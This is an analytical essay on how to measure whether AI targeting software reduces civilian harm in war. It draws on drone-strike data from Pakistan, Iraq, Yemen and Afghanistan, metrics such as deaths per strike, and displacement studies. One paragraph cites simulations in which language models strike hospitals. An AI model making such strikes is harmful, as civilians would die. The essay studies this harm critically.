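This makes it easy to compare software with people unfairly. Suppose analysts studying the same town find 60% of the fighters with a specificity of 98%. They flag 120 fighters and 196 civilians, whereas the software flags 180 fighters and 490 civilians. Supporters of the software can cite the 60 extra fighters, and critics the 294 extra civilians. It would be fairer to raise the software's threshold until it also found 120 fighters, and then compare the number of civilians on each list. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should do worse than people on such a test.

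*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone with at least a set number of suspicious attributes. Raising this threshold cuts false positives very quickly, but past a certain point the system also starts to miss many of its real targets, so its positive predictive value improves more slowly or levels off. That value approaches 100% only when the system flags almost nobody.

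A second, independent source of evidence can help much more. If another test with the same sensitivity and specificity checked the 670 people flagged in the town, it would flag 162 fighters and about 25 civilians again, and the positive predictive value would rise from 27% to 87%. This gain depends on the second test not repeating the first one's mistakes. If both rely on phone records, the calls that lead one test to flag a reporter will probably lead the other to flag the reporter too.

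The value of a percentage reduction in mistakes also depends on the starting error rate. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two in every ten people it flags with one that is wrong about one in a hundred. Halving the share of mistakes would mean 100 fewer civilians flagged per 1,000 names with the first system, but only five fewer with the second. A manufacturer could advertise both as a 50% reduction.

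### From the list to the death toll

Positive predictive value describes the people an army aims at. It leaves out bystanders and gives no idea of how many strikes the army will carry out. Total harm is the product of three factors:

civilian casualties = engagements × share of engagements that harm civilians × casualties per harmful engagement

Suppose an army carries out 100 engagements a month, 10% of them harm civilians, and each of those kills six, so 60 civilians die each month. A new system then halves the share of harmful engagements to 5%, but the army triples its engagements to 300. Now 15 engagements a month kill six civilians each, or 90 in total. Deaths have risen by half, even though each engagement is half as likely to harm civilians. At the 5% rate, the army could carry out up to 200 engagements a month without killing more civilians than before.

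The most obvious way for AI to raise the number of engagements is to find targets faster. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human-led process that might find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could find 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The law permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one, and armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky argues that AI removes some of that practical restraint, so destruction could grow a great deal even if every strike were lawful. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical.

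A target can be listed without being engaged. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts American output in the 2026 campaign against Iran at roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but the 13,000 strikes over 38 days average about 340 a day. Aircraft, munitions and people who can approve strikes may be scarcer than targets. If so, a longer list could let commanders choose targets far from civilians. They could also work further down the list, where the evidence is weaker, and spend less time on each name. Faster target generation can therefore raise or lower the share of engagements that harm civilians.

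Cheaper strikes also tend to raise the number of engagements. An army with a few expensive missiles will probably save them for important targets, but one with thousands of cheap drones can afford to attack a single low-ranking fighter. A small drone may kill fewer bystanders than a large bomb, so casualties per harmful engagement may fall at the same time. Whether total harm falls depends on which change is larger, and on how many drones replace bombs and how many attack people the army would previously have left alone.

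A higher casualty cut-off can change all three factors at once. Suppose an army has 100 possible targets. It expects no civilian deaths at 60 of them, three deaths at each of another 25, and fifteen at each of the last 15. Senior officers refuse every strike above the cut-off. With a cut-off of five deaths, the army attacks 85 targets and expects to kill 75 civilians. With a cut-off of 20, it attacks all 100 and expects to kill 300. It carries out 18% more strikes and expects to kill four times as many civilians, although the software is just as accurate as before. An army that changes its software and its cut-off in the same month will find it hard to tell which one changed the death toll.

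Supporters can reply that accuracy reduces the number of engagements an army needs. Destroying 100 targets takes about 200 strikes if each strike has a 50% chance of success, and about 125 if the chance is 80%. A faster campaign may also end sooner, as Deptula argues. In the example where monthly deaths rise from 60 to 90, a twelve-month war would have to end within eight months for total deaths to be no higher.

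The reply is weaker if the enemy replaces its losses, or if the software keeps adding names. Shereshevsky considers it unresolved whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without AI, or would still attack as widely as people could manage.

The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by Dorsey and Luke Moffett, points out that a strike is technically precise if it hits its intended target. Dorsey and Moffett conclude that precision is a misleading measure when violence grows in scope and frequency. They also ask why civilian harm remains so high if AI systems are more precise. One possible answer is that the number of strikes has grown, so a high death toll alone cannot show that the software classifies people badly.

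### Deaths per what?

Armies and researchers usually divide civilian deaths by some other quantity, because a large war will kill more people than a small one even if both armies take equal care. The result depends heavily on which quantity they choose. Suppose the army's original 100 strikes a month killed 120 fighters and achieved 40 of the commander's objectives, such as destroying a depot or cutting a supply route. The 300 strikes under the new system kill 300 fighters but achieve only 50 objectives, because most of the extra strikes target individual fighters of little importance.

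| Civilian deaths | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per strike | 0.60 | 0.30 | Down 50% |
| Per fighter killed | 0.50 | 0.30 | Down 40% |
| Per military objective achieved | 1.50 | 1.80 | Up 20% |
| Per month | 60 | 90 | Up 50% |

An army could use correct figures to claim that its new system had halved civilian harm, and its critics could use other correct figures to claim that harm had risen by half.

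Civilian deaths per strike is the natural test of the per-strike claim, but it depends on what counts as a strike. If four small drones attack a house that one bomb would have destroyed, and the army records four strikes, the rate falls by three-quarters even if the same number of civilians die. Adding attacks on empty buildings also lowers the rate without making anyone safer. Comparing strikes on similar targets in similar places would avoid much of this distortion.

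The ratio of civilians to fighters killed is often used in public debate, and it is probably the easiest measure to distort. If a campaign kills 50 civilians and 50 fighters, but the army wrongly records 20 of the civilians as fighters, the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.43, because each mistake moves a death from one side of the ratio to the other. In the Gaza survey led by Spagat, the ratio would be about 1.3 civilians per fighter if all the men aged 18 to 64 who died violently were fighters and nobody else was. It would rise steeply if a smaller share of those men were fighters.

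The ratio can be misleading even when everyone agrees on who the dead were. An army that persuades fighters to surrender kills fewer of them, so its ratio gets worse. A strike that destroys an unmanned radar and kills one civilian has no meaningful ratio. The ratio is not a test of proportionality either, because proportionality depends on military advantage, and killing ten cooks may bring less advantage than killing one commander.

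Dividing civilian harm by the number of military objectives achieved comes closer to what supporters of AI want to know, which is how much civilian harm it takes to achieve a given military result. If an army needs several attacks on one target, the harm from all of them also counts against a single objective. But the army decides what its objectives are, and destroying a bridge to stop an offensive counts the same as destroying a shed with two rifles in it. Software that produces thousands of minor targets could make the figure look much better if the army called each of them an objective. An outside researcher would want to see the list of objectives as it stood before the campaign began.

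Monthly totals are closest to what the population experiences. *Double Standards* (2021) uses them to study an American policy that required near certainty that a drone strike would not harm civilians. It uses records of 351 strikes in Pakistan by remotely piloted American drones, and compares the 61 months before the policy with the 43 months after it. If the policy made commanders call off doubtful strikes, the deaths avoided would lower the monthly total, but a rate per strike would include only the strikes that went ahead. But a monthly total also falls if the war is winding down for other reasons.

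Software tests also have their own denominators. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) puts language models in simulated wars and reports their average number of strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, per simulation, over 30 simulations. Because the average is not per strike, a model that makes 30 strikes and hits three hospitals scores worse than one that makes three strikes and hits one, although the second model hits a hospital with a third of its strikes. The count also leaves out bystanders killed in attacks on military targets. The paper separately counts strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as railways and power plants, because attacks on them may be lawful.

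For the campaign claim, total civilian harm over the whole campaign should be lower than the same campaign would have caused without the system. Deaths per objective can help with that comparison when two campaigns differ in size. An army should also publish the three factors behind the total, since a fall caused by safer strikes is better evidence for the software than a fall caused by a ceasefire.

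### Harm that a death count leaves out

Counting only the dead would leave out 61% of the civilian casualties that the Department of War accepts it caused in Yemen in 2025. It could also make a weapon look safer than it is. If someone loses their legs to a smaller warhead when a larger one would have killed them, that is an improvement, but a death count would treat them as unharmed.

Indirect harm takes longer to appear. Besides the loss of services, Morais Figueiredo and Lewis list environmental damage, displacement, permanent disability and psychological trauma among the indirect effects of explosive weapons in towns and cities. By October 2025, 88 states had endorsed a political declaration that commits them to collect and publish data on both the direct and indirect effects of these weapons. Data on indirect effects are hard to link to a targeting system. If ten strikes damage a city's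 power grid and a hospital closes a month later, no single strike caused the patient deaths that follow.

Displacement is easier to measure, at least where people carry phones. On 18 March 2012, an American drone strike on Khanfar Mountain in southern Yemen killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, no civilians. Every measure in the table above would give that strike a score of zero, but the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* reports that about one in twenty people nearby left the area within 24 hours.

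*Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern across Yemen from January 2010 to October 2012, using records of over 12 billion calls and texts from about 6 million subscribers to one phone company. Each record contained an anonymous identifier, the time and the towers that handled the call, which gave a rough location. The study covered 74 of the 108 recorded American drone strikes and excluded the other 34 because they were in areas without phone coverage. It counted subscribers as exposed if they made a call within 15 miles of a strike around the time it happened.

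The researchers then added up how far each exposed person travelled between towers each day, from a week before the strike to three weeks after, and compared each day's total with the total two days before the strike. Because they followed the same people over time, differences between a busy town and a quiet village could not alone explain the result. They found no unusual movement in the days before the strikes, which suggests that people did not expect them.

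On the day of a strike, exposed people travelled 6.47 km (24%) further than usual. Three weeks later they were still travelling 2.47 km further. 4,519 subscribers, or 5.3% of those exposed, left the area for at least a day. About half of them returned within five days, but roughly a quarter stayed away for more than a month. Nearly 90% of the strikes had no reported civilian casualties, so civilian deaths cannot explain most of this movement. However, a strike that killed ten civilians was associated with about 41 more people still displaced after 30 days than a strike that killed none.

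Bertolotti and colleagues also argue that drone strikes displaced more people than comparable violence. They compared the strikes with five other events, including a factory explosion, a bombing at the presidential palace and a gun attack on a police academy. These events displaced an average of 1.7% of the people nearby, none for more than 30 days. They attribute the difference mainly to fear of another strike, since a drone can return without warning. However, five events are a small sample, and the comparison is less one-sided for daily travel, which rose by a larger percentage on the day of three of the events than it did after the drone strikes.

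The estimates of displacement probably miss some people, because the records covered only one company's subscribers and left out most children. They may also count people displaced by other fighting, because American strikes peaked in 2012, while the Yemeni government was on the offensive against al-Qaeda. The researchers checked that the strikes did not coincide with al-Qaeda attacks or known American ground operations, but fighting by Yemeni troops could still account for some of the people who stayed away for weeks.

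These were remotely piloted drones, so the study offers no direct evidence about AI, but it suggests what might happen if AI made strikes more frequent. The 74 strikes displaced an average of about 61 subscribers each, and most of the displaced subscribers left after strikes with no reported civilian deaths. If that pattern held, tripling the number of strikes could displace about three times as many people, even if the new strikes killed no civilians.

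### The objection to thresholds

Some lawyers think all this counting carries a danger. Dorsey fears that computed figures will displace legal judgement, and stresses that the duty to avoid or minimise civilian harm comes before proportionality. An officer should therefore ask whether the army could attack at night or use a smaller bomb before asking whether the remaining harm is excessive. Dorsey traces the faith in numbers to the Vietnam War, when the American military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on enemy presence and government control. Subjective and manipulated data made those scores unreliable.

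Dorsey worries mainly that casualty cut-offs cause anchoring, the tendency to judge things by the first number one sees. A cut-off of ten only determines who must approve a strike, but officers may come to think of nine deaths as acceptable and stop looking for ways to reduce them to two. Software that displays its forecast to a decimal place could strengthen that habit. The Pentagon had dropped casualty cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018, according to Dorsey, although they still influence allied forces.

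Shereshevsky would use thresholds for the opposite purpose. One proposal would presume an AI-assisted strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, and another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either would limit the extra attacks that AI makes possible. Shereshevsky admits that states would struggle to agree on what counts as a high-value target, and that a fixed limit might encourage defenders to place more of their fighters among civilians. A fixed limit could also have the anchoring effect Dorsey describes, so that every strike just below it starts to look lawful.

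Refusing to use numbers is also risky. The law requires every feasible precaution, and Wolf argues that feasibility depends on weighing the civilians a precaution would spare against the military disadvantage it would cause. A commander who does not know how often the software is wrong cannot estimate what an extra hour of checking would achieve. However, an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm is unlawful even if civilian deaths are falling across the campaign.

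Dorsey also accepts measurement, and wants armed forces to compare the harm they forecast before a strike with the harm they find afterwards, using the same categories for both. If an army forecasts one civilian death in each of 100 strikes and the strikes kill 300 civilians, then even commanders who weighed the forecasts carefully were relying on a figure that was too low.

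## How often do human-run strikes harm civilians?

Judging whether software would spare civilians requires knowing how often human-run strikes harm them, but no single figure exists. The share of human-run strikes that killed civilians ranges from less than 1% to about two-thirds, depending on the campaign, the year and who counted. People chose and approved all of these strikes, mostly before armies had AI-based decision support.

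### Pakistan: one campaign, several rates

From 2004 the United States used remotely piloted drones to attack suspected militants in Pakistan's tribal areas. In 2014 the research organisation CNA calculated that about 8% of the strikes since 2011 had caused civilian casualties, with a sharp fall in 2013. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) sets out CNA's analysis of the whole campaign. The analysis relied on two tallies of press reports, one by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London and one by New America, and used the lowest reported number of civilian deaths for each strike.

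| Period | Strikes that killed civilians (Bureau) | Strikes that killed civilians (New America, adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 64% | 70% |
| 2008–2009 | 34% | 32% |
| 2010–2013 | 13% | 14% |
| Whole period | 20% | 20% |

New America lists some of the dead as "unknown", and the adjusted column includes them as civilians, as the law requires in cases of doubt. Without them, New America's rate for the whole period would be 9% instead of 20%.

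A new system could have half the 20% average rate and still do worse than American drone crews did after 2011. The earliest rate would be even easier to beat, and it is based on very few strikes. Lewis and Vavrichek add that American and allied counterterrorism operations in Afghanistan had significantly lower rates than those in Pakistan, though the two campaigns are not directly comparable.

American officials gave a much lower figure. In June 2011 John Brennan, then the White House counterterrorism adviser, said that American drones had not caused "a single collateral death" in a year. Lawfare contrasts his statement with the Bureau's count, which put civilian deaths at 84 to 193 in 2010 and 52 to 146 in 2011.

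### Iraq: one strike in five, or one in 157

Tallies of press reports miss deaths that nobody reported, and they may also miss strikes that hurt nobody. To get a proper rate, someone has to visit every place that was bombed. Khan and Gopal (2017) did this for *The Uncounted*, an investigation for *The New York Times Magazine*. They visited all 103 sites that aircraft had hit in the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara and in Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul, while Islamic State held these parts of northern Iraq.

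The two journalists used satellite images to find the damage and excluded buildings wrecked by ground fighting or demolition. They interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments, weapons and fighters' remains. Local administrators, security forces or health officials then had to confirm each alleged death.

The Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, so analysts at the American-led coalition's air base in Qatar compared the sites' coordinates with the coalition's strike log. They classed a site as a "probable" coalition strike if the log showed one within 50 metres.

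| Sites | Number | Sites where civilians died | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | At least 21 |
| Within 600 metres of one | 65 | 15 (23%) | At least 54 |

The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. Khan and Gopal put the true rate at 31 times that, or about one in five.

Part of that multiple may reflect where the journalists looked. The official rate covers all of Iraq, but the journalists worked in built-up areas and went from house to house. A bomb that hits a trench in open country leaves no ruined house to find and probably has fewer civilians near it. The sample is also small. If the 30 probable coalition strikes were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be roughly 10% to 37%. The low end is still about 15 times the official rate.

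The official count was too low in the places they visited. Khan told Airwars that the 103 strikes had killed 75 civilians and that the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths. The coalition's strike log was also unreliable. The nearest logged strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant.

The rate also varied by place. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, or about one in three. The journalists report a rate of one in five for all 103 strikes, which implies that about eight of the other 63 killed civilians, or one in eight. Most of Shura's residents had left before most of the bombing there.

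Several of the limits that Khan and Gopal described to Airwars suggest that the rate for the whole war was higher. They did not survey western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians, or any strike after December 2016, when the coalition let more commanders call in strikes. They could not count the children of Islamic State members, whose families had fled or were in detention camps. The coalition also had better informants in this region than in Anbar province, because a large local tribe had long worked with American forces. One in five is a reasonable baseline for bombing occupied Iraqi towns before 2017, but a poor one for drone strikes on remote compounds.

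More planning should make civilian harm less common. McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* reports that fewer than 1% of pre-planned American operations that followed the full estimation process caused collateral damage. But such a figure can include only harm that someone noticed. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The strike was planned, and the coalition believed the target was an Islamic State headquarters. Its staff judged the allegation of civilian deaths credible within six weeks but left the four deaths out of the public tally for more than a year, which a spokesman called "an administrative oversight".

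### Did a stricter rule save civilians?

If people can sharply reduce civilian deaths by changing a rule, an autonomous system should have to beat the results people get under the better rule. The best-known test of such a change is the "near certainty" standard for sparing civilians, which President Obama announced in May 2013 for strikes outside active war zones. It replaced a "reasonable certainty" standard that tolerated some civilian casualties.

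*Double Standards*, by Shyam Raman, Paul Lushenko and Sarah Kreps, estimates the effect of the change in Pakistan. The researchers used the Bureau's records, took the midpoint between the lowest and highest toll for each strike, and added up the deaths by month. They dated the new standard to July 2011, almost two years before the speech.

Their method, regression discontinuity in time, fits one line to the months before a cut-off date and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. In its simplest form the equation is:

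deaths = α + β × after + γ × t + δ × after × t + ε

*t* is the number of months since July 2011, *after* is 0 before that date and 1 from then on, and ε is the variation that the lines don't explain. γ is the trend before the cut-off, and δ is the change in that trend. β, the sudden jump at the cut-off, measures the effect of the rule only if nothing else that affects civilian deaths changed abruptly at the same time.

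The researchers ran the calculation on a narrow window of 16 to 22 months on either side of the cut-off, where the two periods are most alike, and on a wider one of four years. The p-values in brackets give the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing had really changed at the cut-off.

| Outcome | Narrow window | Four-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per month | −12.6 (p = 0.07) | −8.5 (p = 0.14) |
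| Civilian deaths per strike | −2.2 (p = 0.10) | −1.1 (p = 0.23) |
| Fighters' share of all deaths | +19.6 points (p = 0.09) | +11.9 points (p = 0.15) |

The paper's headline results, about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month and 2 fewer per strike, come from the narrow window. The paper reports them as statistically significant based on less cautious versions of the calculation. The p-values above come from the most cautious version, and none is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

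They also estimated how many people the rule had saved. For every strike after July 2011, they randomly drew the death toll of a strike that Obama had authorised under the old standard, and repeated this 5,000 times. The draws averaged 2.8 civilian deaths per strike. Subtracting the actual tolls gave an estimate of 320 deaths averted. This simulation assumes that without the rule, strikes would have stayed as deadly as before for years, so the estimate also includes any reduction in deaths that had other causes.

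The study did pass some useful checks. The same method found no sudden change in the number of strikes, the number of fighters killed or the weather in July 2011. When the researchers left out the period between July 2011 and the speech, the estimated fall grew to about 15 deaths a month.

The cut-off date is the weakest part. The researchers name two former officials they interviewed, and the standard reportedly took effect between 18 and 30 months before the speech. The researchers chose July 2011 partly because a statistical search of the casualty data found a sharp break there. Searching for the date when deaths fell most, and then testing whether deaths fell at that date, makes a positive result much more likely. The choice also matters a great deal because a test at the date of the speech would have had a much smaller fall to detect. By the paper's own totals, the monthly average had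 already dropped from 11.9 before July 2011 to about 3.6 between then and the speech.

Much of the improvement also came before either date. In the Lewis and Vavrichek figures, the share of strikes that killed civilians halved between the first period and 2008–2009, then more than halved again from 2010. The regression allows for a steady trend, but equipment and intelligence may not have improved at a steady rate.

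The researchers found no significant jump when they looked at individual strikes instead of monthly totals. They reply that the policy aimed to reduce the overall toll, which is a strange defence because officials had to apply the policy to one strike at a time. A better defence is that tolls may vary so much from strike to strike that a real change is hard to detect, but that leaves the question open.

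Monthly civilian deaths fell partly because the average number of strikes dropped from 5.2 a month to 3.2. At the old rate of 2.3 civilian deaths per strike, that alone would have cut monthly deaths from 11.9 to about 7.3. They fell to 1.7, so more than half of the fall must have another explanation.

The data have problems too. The paper's text gives 351 strikes, with 61 months before the cut-off and 43 after it, but its summary statistics add up to 430 strikes and imply 51 months before and 53 after. Both versions total 104 months, far fewer than the period the data cover, so the study apparently leaves out months with no strikes. The Bureau's range for 2010 is also wide enough to move the monthly toll by about 4.5 deaths in either direction, which is large compared with an effect of 12.

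Bennett-Jones (2015), writing for the Bureau, lists other possible causes: drones that could stay airborne longer, missiles with smaller warheads, and better intelligence from the war in Afghanistan. Yemen offers a rough check, since the standard applied there too. At least 54 strikes before the speech killed 49 to 56 civilians, and 23 strikes after it killed 7 to 24. Bennett-Jones sees no trend like Pakistan's. But the rate was 0.9 to 1.0 civilian deaths per strike before the speech and 0.3 to 1.0 after it, so the figures are consistent with either a large fall or no fall.

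The rule probably helped, but the estimate of 12 deaths a month is too uncertain to treat as a measured effect. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the researchers also say that protecting civilians in this way involved no trade-off with military needs. Their study cannot establish this, because they did not track what happened to the targets that the stricter rule spared. However, strikes on the same territory did become far less deadly for civilians while people were still making the decisions.

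### Why people get it wrong

Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half the cases where American forces in Afghanistan killed civilians, they had mistaken the civilians for fighters. Commanders had long assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. Efforts to reduce the harm between 2006 and 2008 failed, they argue, because they were based on that assumption.

Misidentification accounts for at least as large a share in other sources. Among pre-planned American operations that caused collateral damage, McNeal attributes 70% of cases to failed target identification, 22% to weapon malfunctions and only 8% to harm that commanders had expected and accepted. Of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found that about half had no discernible Islamic State target nearby and about a third had hit close to one.

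Some mistakes come from misreading what people are doing. Lewis and Vavrichek describe troops killing Afghans who seemed to be planting bombs but were digging drainage ditches. Other mistakes come from judging people hostile because of who they are with. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew mistook two vehicles for a Taliban convoy, and when a third joined them, the crew counted it as hostile too. A helicopter attacked all three, causing dozens of civilian casualties.

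Information also goes out of date. An informant in Qaiyara saw an Islamic State mortar under some trees near the rail yard and reported its position. By the time the coalition acted, someone had moved the mortar, and the strike killed five members of a family living nearby.

In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, Margulies also cites confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The US Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias and a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Margulies faults some units for invoking self-defence too readily, which let them avoid the slower checks that senior commanders had imposed.

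The other main group of errors involves civilians whom nobody saw. They may be indoors when staff prepare the collateral damage estimate, or arrive afterward. People moving into the area at the last moment were a leading cause of harm in recent American operations, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire, so they can miss people entering the area. Crews in Afghanistan learned to zoom out first. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists similar American targeting errors, as well as secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off stored ammunition.

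### Which of these errors could software remove?

Software is most likely to help prevent failures of attention, which the alerts proposed by Lewis and Ilachinski are meant to catch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how the American company Palantir demonstrated software that combines several sources of data to look for civilians in or beside a proposed target. The demonstration is not evidence that the software reduces civilian deaths, but the problem it addresses is real.

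Missing information is much harder to fix. Software could have flagged the report about the mortar as old, but it could not have detected that the mortar was gone. The coalition filmed the Razzo houses with drones before bombing them, and the footage showed no women or children. Khan pointed out to Airwars that many women rarely left home under Islamic State. A program trained to recognise family homes by the people coming and going would probably make the same mistake, and might report higher confidence in it. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it is used.

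Automation could make guilt by association worse. A program that scores people by their contacts or movements would repeat the Uruzgan crew's reasoning about the third vehicle, and could apply it to thousands of people. The effect on confirmation bias is less clear. Software has no personal stake in a theory, but it will reproduce analysts' errors if it is trained on cases they labelled wrongly.

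Some of the best remedies require a different plan. One unit in Afghanistan placed snipers in advance so it would not have to call in air strikes on buildings. Lewis and Ilachinski considered such open-ended choices a poor fit for AI, though they were judging the narrow systems of 2022. They thought a program might handle the simpler task of pausing an attack when it detected certain warning signs. A helicopter crew did something similar when it took a second look from another angle at two people digging in a road and saw that they were children.

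As a rough estimate, software that caught half of all misidentifications and introduced no new ones would prevent 35% of harmful incidents on McNeal's figures and about 25% on the Afghan figures. That would save many lives, but most harmful incidents would still happen.

### Do armies check their forecasts against results?

American planners estimate collateral damage using computer models that account for factors such as the weapon, the terrain, the buildings and the number of people likely to be there. According to McNeal, the process is meant to keep the chance of seriously injuring or killing a non-combatant below 10%. This could be tested by checking whether fewer than one in ten of the strikes that met the standard did such harm, but Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that armed forces did not use the results of real operations to calibrate or refine these models.

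They identify two further faults. The estimate describes one moment, and no standard tool checks whether the scene has changed by the time of the attack. The estimate also relies on normal patterns of life, which war disrupts. Planners may assume that families have fled an area of heavy fighting when they are hiding indoors.

Forecasts of civilian harm can also be too high, which may lead commanders to call off strikes that would have hurt nobody. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the process wherever its forecasts are systematically too high or too low.

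Forecasts of civilian harm can be checked only if casualties are counted reliably after each strike. In July 2008 American aircraft attacked a group of people in Deh Bala, in eastern Afghanistan. A military spokesman said that the strike had harmed only combatants. The victims were civilians walking to a wedding, and a later American inquiry confirmed dozens of casualties. If the first assessment had stood, any forecast of no civilian harm would have been recorded as correct, and software trained on those records would have learned to rate such strikes as safe.

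### Which people should the software have to beat?

The average civilian harm from current human-run strikes is the easiest baseline to find and to beat. There is a case for using it if an army would otherwise carry on as before, because it then reflects the harm civilians would face without the new system. But the average includes rushed strikes, poor video and skipped procedures, all of which an army can fix without buying a targeting system.

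Margulies argues that armed forces should set goals based on best practice and try to preserve or restore their best past performance. For drone strikes like those in Pakistan, that would mean comparing a new system with the 8% of strikes that harmed civilians after 2011, or the lower rate of 2013, instead of the 20% average. Another example is Afghanistan, where civilian harm fell by 20% within a year after analysts worked out how civilians were being harmed and commanders changed their guidance, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. There was no comparison group, so some of that fall might have happened anyway. Best practice can also be an unfair standard if it comes from easier conditions, since a pilot supporting troops under fire in Mosul lacks the advantages of a drone crew watching a remote compound for days.

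Measuring what the software itself contributes requires comparing it with people who have the same sensors, the same rules and enough time. Suppose that 20 in every 100 strikes harm civilians under current practice, and that the figure drops to 10 after an army introduces a program along with better cameras and an extra hour of surveillance. If analysts with the same cameras and extra hour would have harmed civilians in only 8 of every 100 strikes, the improvement came from the cameras and the extra hour, and the program made the results worse, even though the army could say that AI had halved the harm.

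In a comparison that gives people and software "the same time", the people should have as long as the target allows, not just the few seconds that a computer needs. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Deptula recalls planners in 2015 saying that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Much of that delay may have been wasteful, but analysts do have time to check a building that will still be there next week. People have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so software may be the better choice there for its speed alone.

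The fairest test of the claim that software distinguishes civilians better is to compare it with a competent human team that has the same information, the same rules and as much time as the situation permits. An army deciding whether to buy the system should also compare it with the army's own best record, because a stricter approval rule or a wider camera view might save as many civilians for less money. Where no radio link works, the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon system may be an artillery barrage or no attack at all, which would have very different effects on civilians.

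## What happened when drones and AI targeting were introduced?

American officials once made much the same promise about drones that supporters now make about AI. A remotely piloted drone can watch a target for hours, send back detailed video and fire a small guided missile. The US government described its drone strikes as "surgical". Researchers could check this claim in Afghanistan, where drones and crewed aircraft were attacking the same enemy. People chose the targets there, so the comparison involves no AI. The later evidence from Somalia, Gaza and Iran concerns decision-support systems, not autonomous weapon systems.

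### Ten times the risk

Larry Lewis of CNA studied air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, using the military's classified records of strikes and the resulting civilian casualties. The full study is classified, but the military published an executive summary in June 2013. *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan*, a post on geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, reproduces the summary's opening paragraph. Drones caused about as many civilian casualties "per incident" as crewed aircraft did, but were about ten times as likely to cause them "per engagement".

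The Pentagon would not explain the difference between the two terms, so Gregory asked Lewis, whose answer appears in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. By "incident" Lewis meant a civilian casualty incident, an engagement that kills or injures at least one civilian. The first figure therefore measures how severe the harm was when a strike harmed civilians, and the second measures how often that happened.

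Suppose that crewed aircraft harm civilians in 1% of their engagements and drones in 10%, and that each such incident causes four casualties. Both then cause four casualties per incident, but drones cause 0.4 per engagement and crewed aircraft 0.04. Defenders and critics of drones could each cite an accurate comparison that supports their side.

Both figures are rates, not totals. The first *Guardian* report of the study said that drone strikes had caused ten times more civilian casualties than crewed aircraft, which does not follow from a tenfold difference in risk. Drones accounted for only about 5% or 6% of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan during that period. At the rates above, if drones carried out 100 of 2,000 engagements, they would have 10 harmful engagements and cause 40 casualties, while crewed aircraft would have 19 and cause 76. The totals would be equal if drones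 carried out one engagement in eleven. A risky new system can therefore look fairly harmless in a campaign total while an army still uses it sparingly.

CNA attributes the extra risk to a failure to deal with other parts of the targeting process, such as planning and training, "despite some desirable characteristics" of the drones, and Lewis did not blame the aircraft. In an article with Sarah Holewinski, who then ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict, Lewis wrote that drone operators and the analysts who worked with them had little training in avoiding civilian harm. The Guardian's *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (2013) quotes Holewinski as saying that jet pilots had reduced their casualty rates once they received clear directives and training. Commanders wanted more drone missions, and giving crews more training would have meant flying fewer.

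The timing fits this explanation, because General Stanley McChrystal had announced measures to reduce civilian casualties from air operations before the study period began. Drones were therefore compared with crewed aircraft whose pilots had recently been under pressure to improve, and they might have done better against the crewed aircraft of 2008. If training was the main cause, the gap should have narrowed after drone crews received the same training, but no published study has tracked whether it did.

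### Were the missions alike?

On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter pointed out that nobody outside the government could check the finding, because the report and its data were classified. Outsiders did not know how Lewis defined a civilian, or how he established that training was the cause. Carpenter still thought the result might well be valid, since the Pentagon had little reason to exaggerate civilian casualties. One reader replied that some people in the US Air Force did have a reason to make drones look worse than fighter jets. Other readers asked whether the two kinds of aircraft had done the same job.

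A different mix of missions could in principle produce the whole gap. Suppose attacks harm civilians 0.5% of the time in open country and 10% of the time in villages, whichever aircraft carries them out. If crewed aircraft fly 95% of their missions over open country and drones fly 95% of theirs over villages, then about 1% of crewed engagements and 9.5% of drone engagements harm civilians. Drones look almost ten times as dangerous, although both aircraft are equally safe on the same type of mission. But this requires an extreme split, and if both flew half their missions over villages, mission type would explain none of the gap.

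Lewis's figure could instead understate the disadvantage of drones if crewed aircraft flew more of the missions defending troops under fire, which leave little time to look for civilians. The published summary gives no breakdown that would settle this. Lewis told Gregory that he would not necessarily expect the same ratio in another place or period.

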